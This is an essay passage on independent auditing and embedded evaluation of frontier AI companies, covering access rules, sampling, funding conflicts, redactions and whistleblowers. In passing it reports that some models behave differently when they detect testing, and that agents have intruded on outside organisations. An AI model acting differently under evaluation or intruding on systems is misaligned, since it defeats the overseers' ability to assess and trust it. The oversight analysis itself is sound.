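The rules on talking to staff are the weakest part of OpenAI's programme. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they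 could see what employees tell each other. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He's right that it falls short, since Transluce says the same about its own access. OpenAI could still keep the promise later, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. None of the embedded teams seems to have published findings yet, so it isn't yet clear how much difference the extra access makes.

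Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could presumably decline to invite them again.

### How an audit would work

An auditor compares what a company did with a stated standard and gives an opinion, a narrower task than that of an embedded evaluator, who can pursue open questions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of assessment to companies' safety and security practices, a much broader scope than model testing. Their co-authors include people at METR and Apollo Research, who know the work well but have a stake in how the field develops.

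The auditor and company first agree on which version of the framework, which models and which months the audit will cover. The cut-off date can matter a lot. For example, Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July, so an audit of the same period would have missed two of the unreleased models that METR later examined.

The auditor next sets the criteria by turning each promise into a question that the auditor can answer from records, such as "Did the company test this model with its refusals switched off before staff began using it widely?" If a promise is vague, the company should write down its interpretation before the auditor opens any files, and the auditor should publish that interpretation. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to decide whether its misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy before it knew that a release was in question.

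An auditor can't read everything, so the third step is sampling. Suppose a company made 200 decisions last year to give staff access to model weights, and ten of them broke its rules. An auditor who checks 30 at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one decision broke the rules, the chance falls to 15%, even though that decision might have let a thief copy the model. Random sampling is therefore likely to detect repeated violations but can easily miss a single serious one. The auditor should check every decision to release a dangerous model or lift an important safeguard, and sample the routine ones.

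The auditor then gives an opinion. The four kinds used in financial auditing would also suit frameworks: the company complied, it complied with stated exceptions, it didn't comply, or there wasn't enough evidence to decide. The last opinion needs to be embarrassing for the company. Otherwise, the company could avoid a bad opinion by keeping poor records.

Finally, the auditor publishes the opinion with the methods, the limits and a list of the evidence the company refused to provide. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators used it too, readers could more easily tell thorough examinations from ones in which the company chose what the evaluator saw.

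### Who pays, and who can say no

Auditors have a reason to please whoever pays them. METR avoids the most obvious form of this conflict by relying on donations. It takes no fee from the companies it examines, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce isn't taking payment for its OpenAI pilot either, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

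Anthropic has a more conventional arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose work it funds directly. The two have also run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide notes. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, and Accenture doesn't seem to meet that standard. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not depend on Anthropic, but a harsh report could still damage a valuable partnership.

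But donations may not be enough to pay for examiners at every company, and donors can have their own views about AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work. It also says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, far more than METR has raised. The common industry fund in Anthropic's June proposal would pay examiners with company money while giving them some independence from the company they examine.

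Money isn't the only source of pressure. An evaluator who takes no fee still needs the company's permission to come back next year, and a non-profit whose reputation depends on unusual access has a lot to lose. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable, but it could use the same power to keep out a demanding examiner. Some simple rules would help:

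- The company appoints an evaluator for a fixed term and can't end it early because of a finding.
- If the company rejects a member of the team, it gives its reason to someone outside the company.
- Evaluators follow the same kind of conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods that Khan suggests for government staff. OpenAI's protocols already cover both.

### Redactions, secrets and short deadlines

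METR's study of Anthropic's progress is the clearest example of how redaction limits checking. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

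That's a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't give the public a reason to trust the redactions. A regulator or a second auditor could read the full text and check whether each redaction is justified. The public might then learn, for example, that 12 of a company's 14 redactions protected technical secrets and the other two removed unflattering results. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than leaving the decision to OpenAI's managers, but a regulator would be more independent.

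Evaluators can also tell readers what they have left out. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. After METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, who works there, listed the material METR had removed, including extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the cuts hadn't affected its conclusions. Readers then know what is missing, but they still have to trust the evaluator's claim that it doesn't change the conclusions.

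The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because one evaluator may work for several rivals and may be easier to hack than the companies. In March 2026, someone stole a key that gave METR paid access to public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

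Companies can reduce the risk of leaks without keeping evaluators out. OpenAI and Anthropic provide evaluators with company devices, so the most sensitive files needn't end up on an evaluator's servers. Anthropic also separates its embedded METR team from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. With these protections, the risk of leaks is a good reason to control where evaluators work, but not to withhold safety evidence from them.

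Short deadlines are easier to fix. METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, and it thought more effort might have produced higher scores (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). A rushed test can still show that a model is dangerous, but a low score on one isn't very reassuring. Testers should therefore publish how long they had and be free to say that it wasn't enough. Companies could also let them begin during training, when a delay is less disruptive than in the week before a launch.

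Some models behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them, so examiners should also study records of ordinary use.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees can reveal things that an outside inspector would not find. An engineer may know that her manager signed off on a test nobody ran, even though the paperwork looks in order. She may also be mistaken or have a grudge, so an auditor or prosecutor can best use her account to decide which records to check.

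Employees will speak up only if they feel safe. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If they are, the dispute could also weaken OpenAI's embedded evaluations, because interviews are of little use when people are too nervous to be honest.

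Readers of a framework can confirm that the company has a process for raising concerns, but not that anyone trusts it. In the framework, the company could also promise that employees may speak privately to the auditor about anything within the audit's scope, without asking permission.

Incident reports are more useful when they come from the victim. Hugging Face, for example, didn't need OpenAI's permission to report that someone had attacked it. Such a report proves that a safeguard failed at least once, but it can't show how often it works.

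Victims' reports can also help an auditor test the company's own records. Suppose outside organisations independently report ten intrusions by a company's agents, and the company's log contains only four. The log has probably missed many other incidents, including some that no victim noticed. The auditor should doubt any claim in a system card that relies on that log. The auditor would still need internal access to find out why the incidents happened. METR's approach to such investigations includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and examining whether the model's training encouraged the behaviour.

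### A pilot that could settle the question

METR's work on the automated research threshold suggests that outsiders with internal access can find things that published documents don't reveal. But that work covered only one clause at one company, and METR chose an unusually important question. A pilot could show how common such discoveries are.

Three companies could each submit 40 promises from their frameworks to two teams. The first team would use only public documents, and the second would also get internal records and private interviews. Each team would mark every promise as kept, broken or impossible to judge, without seeing the other team's answers. A third group with full access would settle the disagreements.

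The most important number would be how many promises the first team marked as kept but the second found broken. If the second team found several at each company, it would be hard to argue that publication alone is enough. If it found none, annual audits would look like an expensive way to reassure readers.

The second team might also find nothing because it missed problems that were there. To check this, someone outside the team could plant ten harmless errors in a copy of the records, such as a missing signature or a test result from the wrong version of a model. Outsiders would have good reason to trust a clean opinion from auditors who found nine of the errors. If the auditors found only two, the companies would need better ones before anyone could learn much from the rest of the results.
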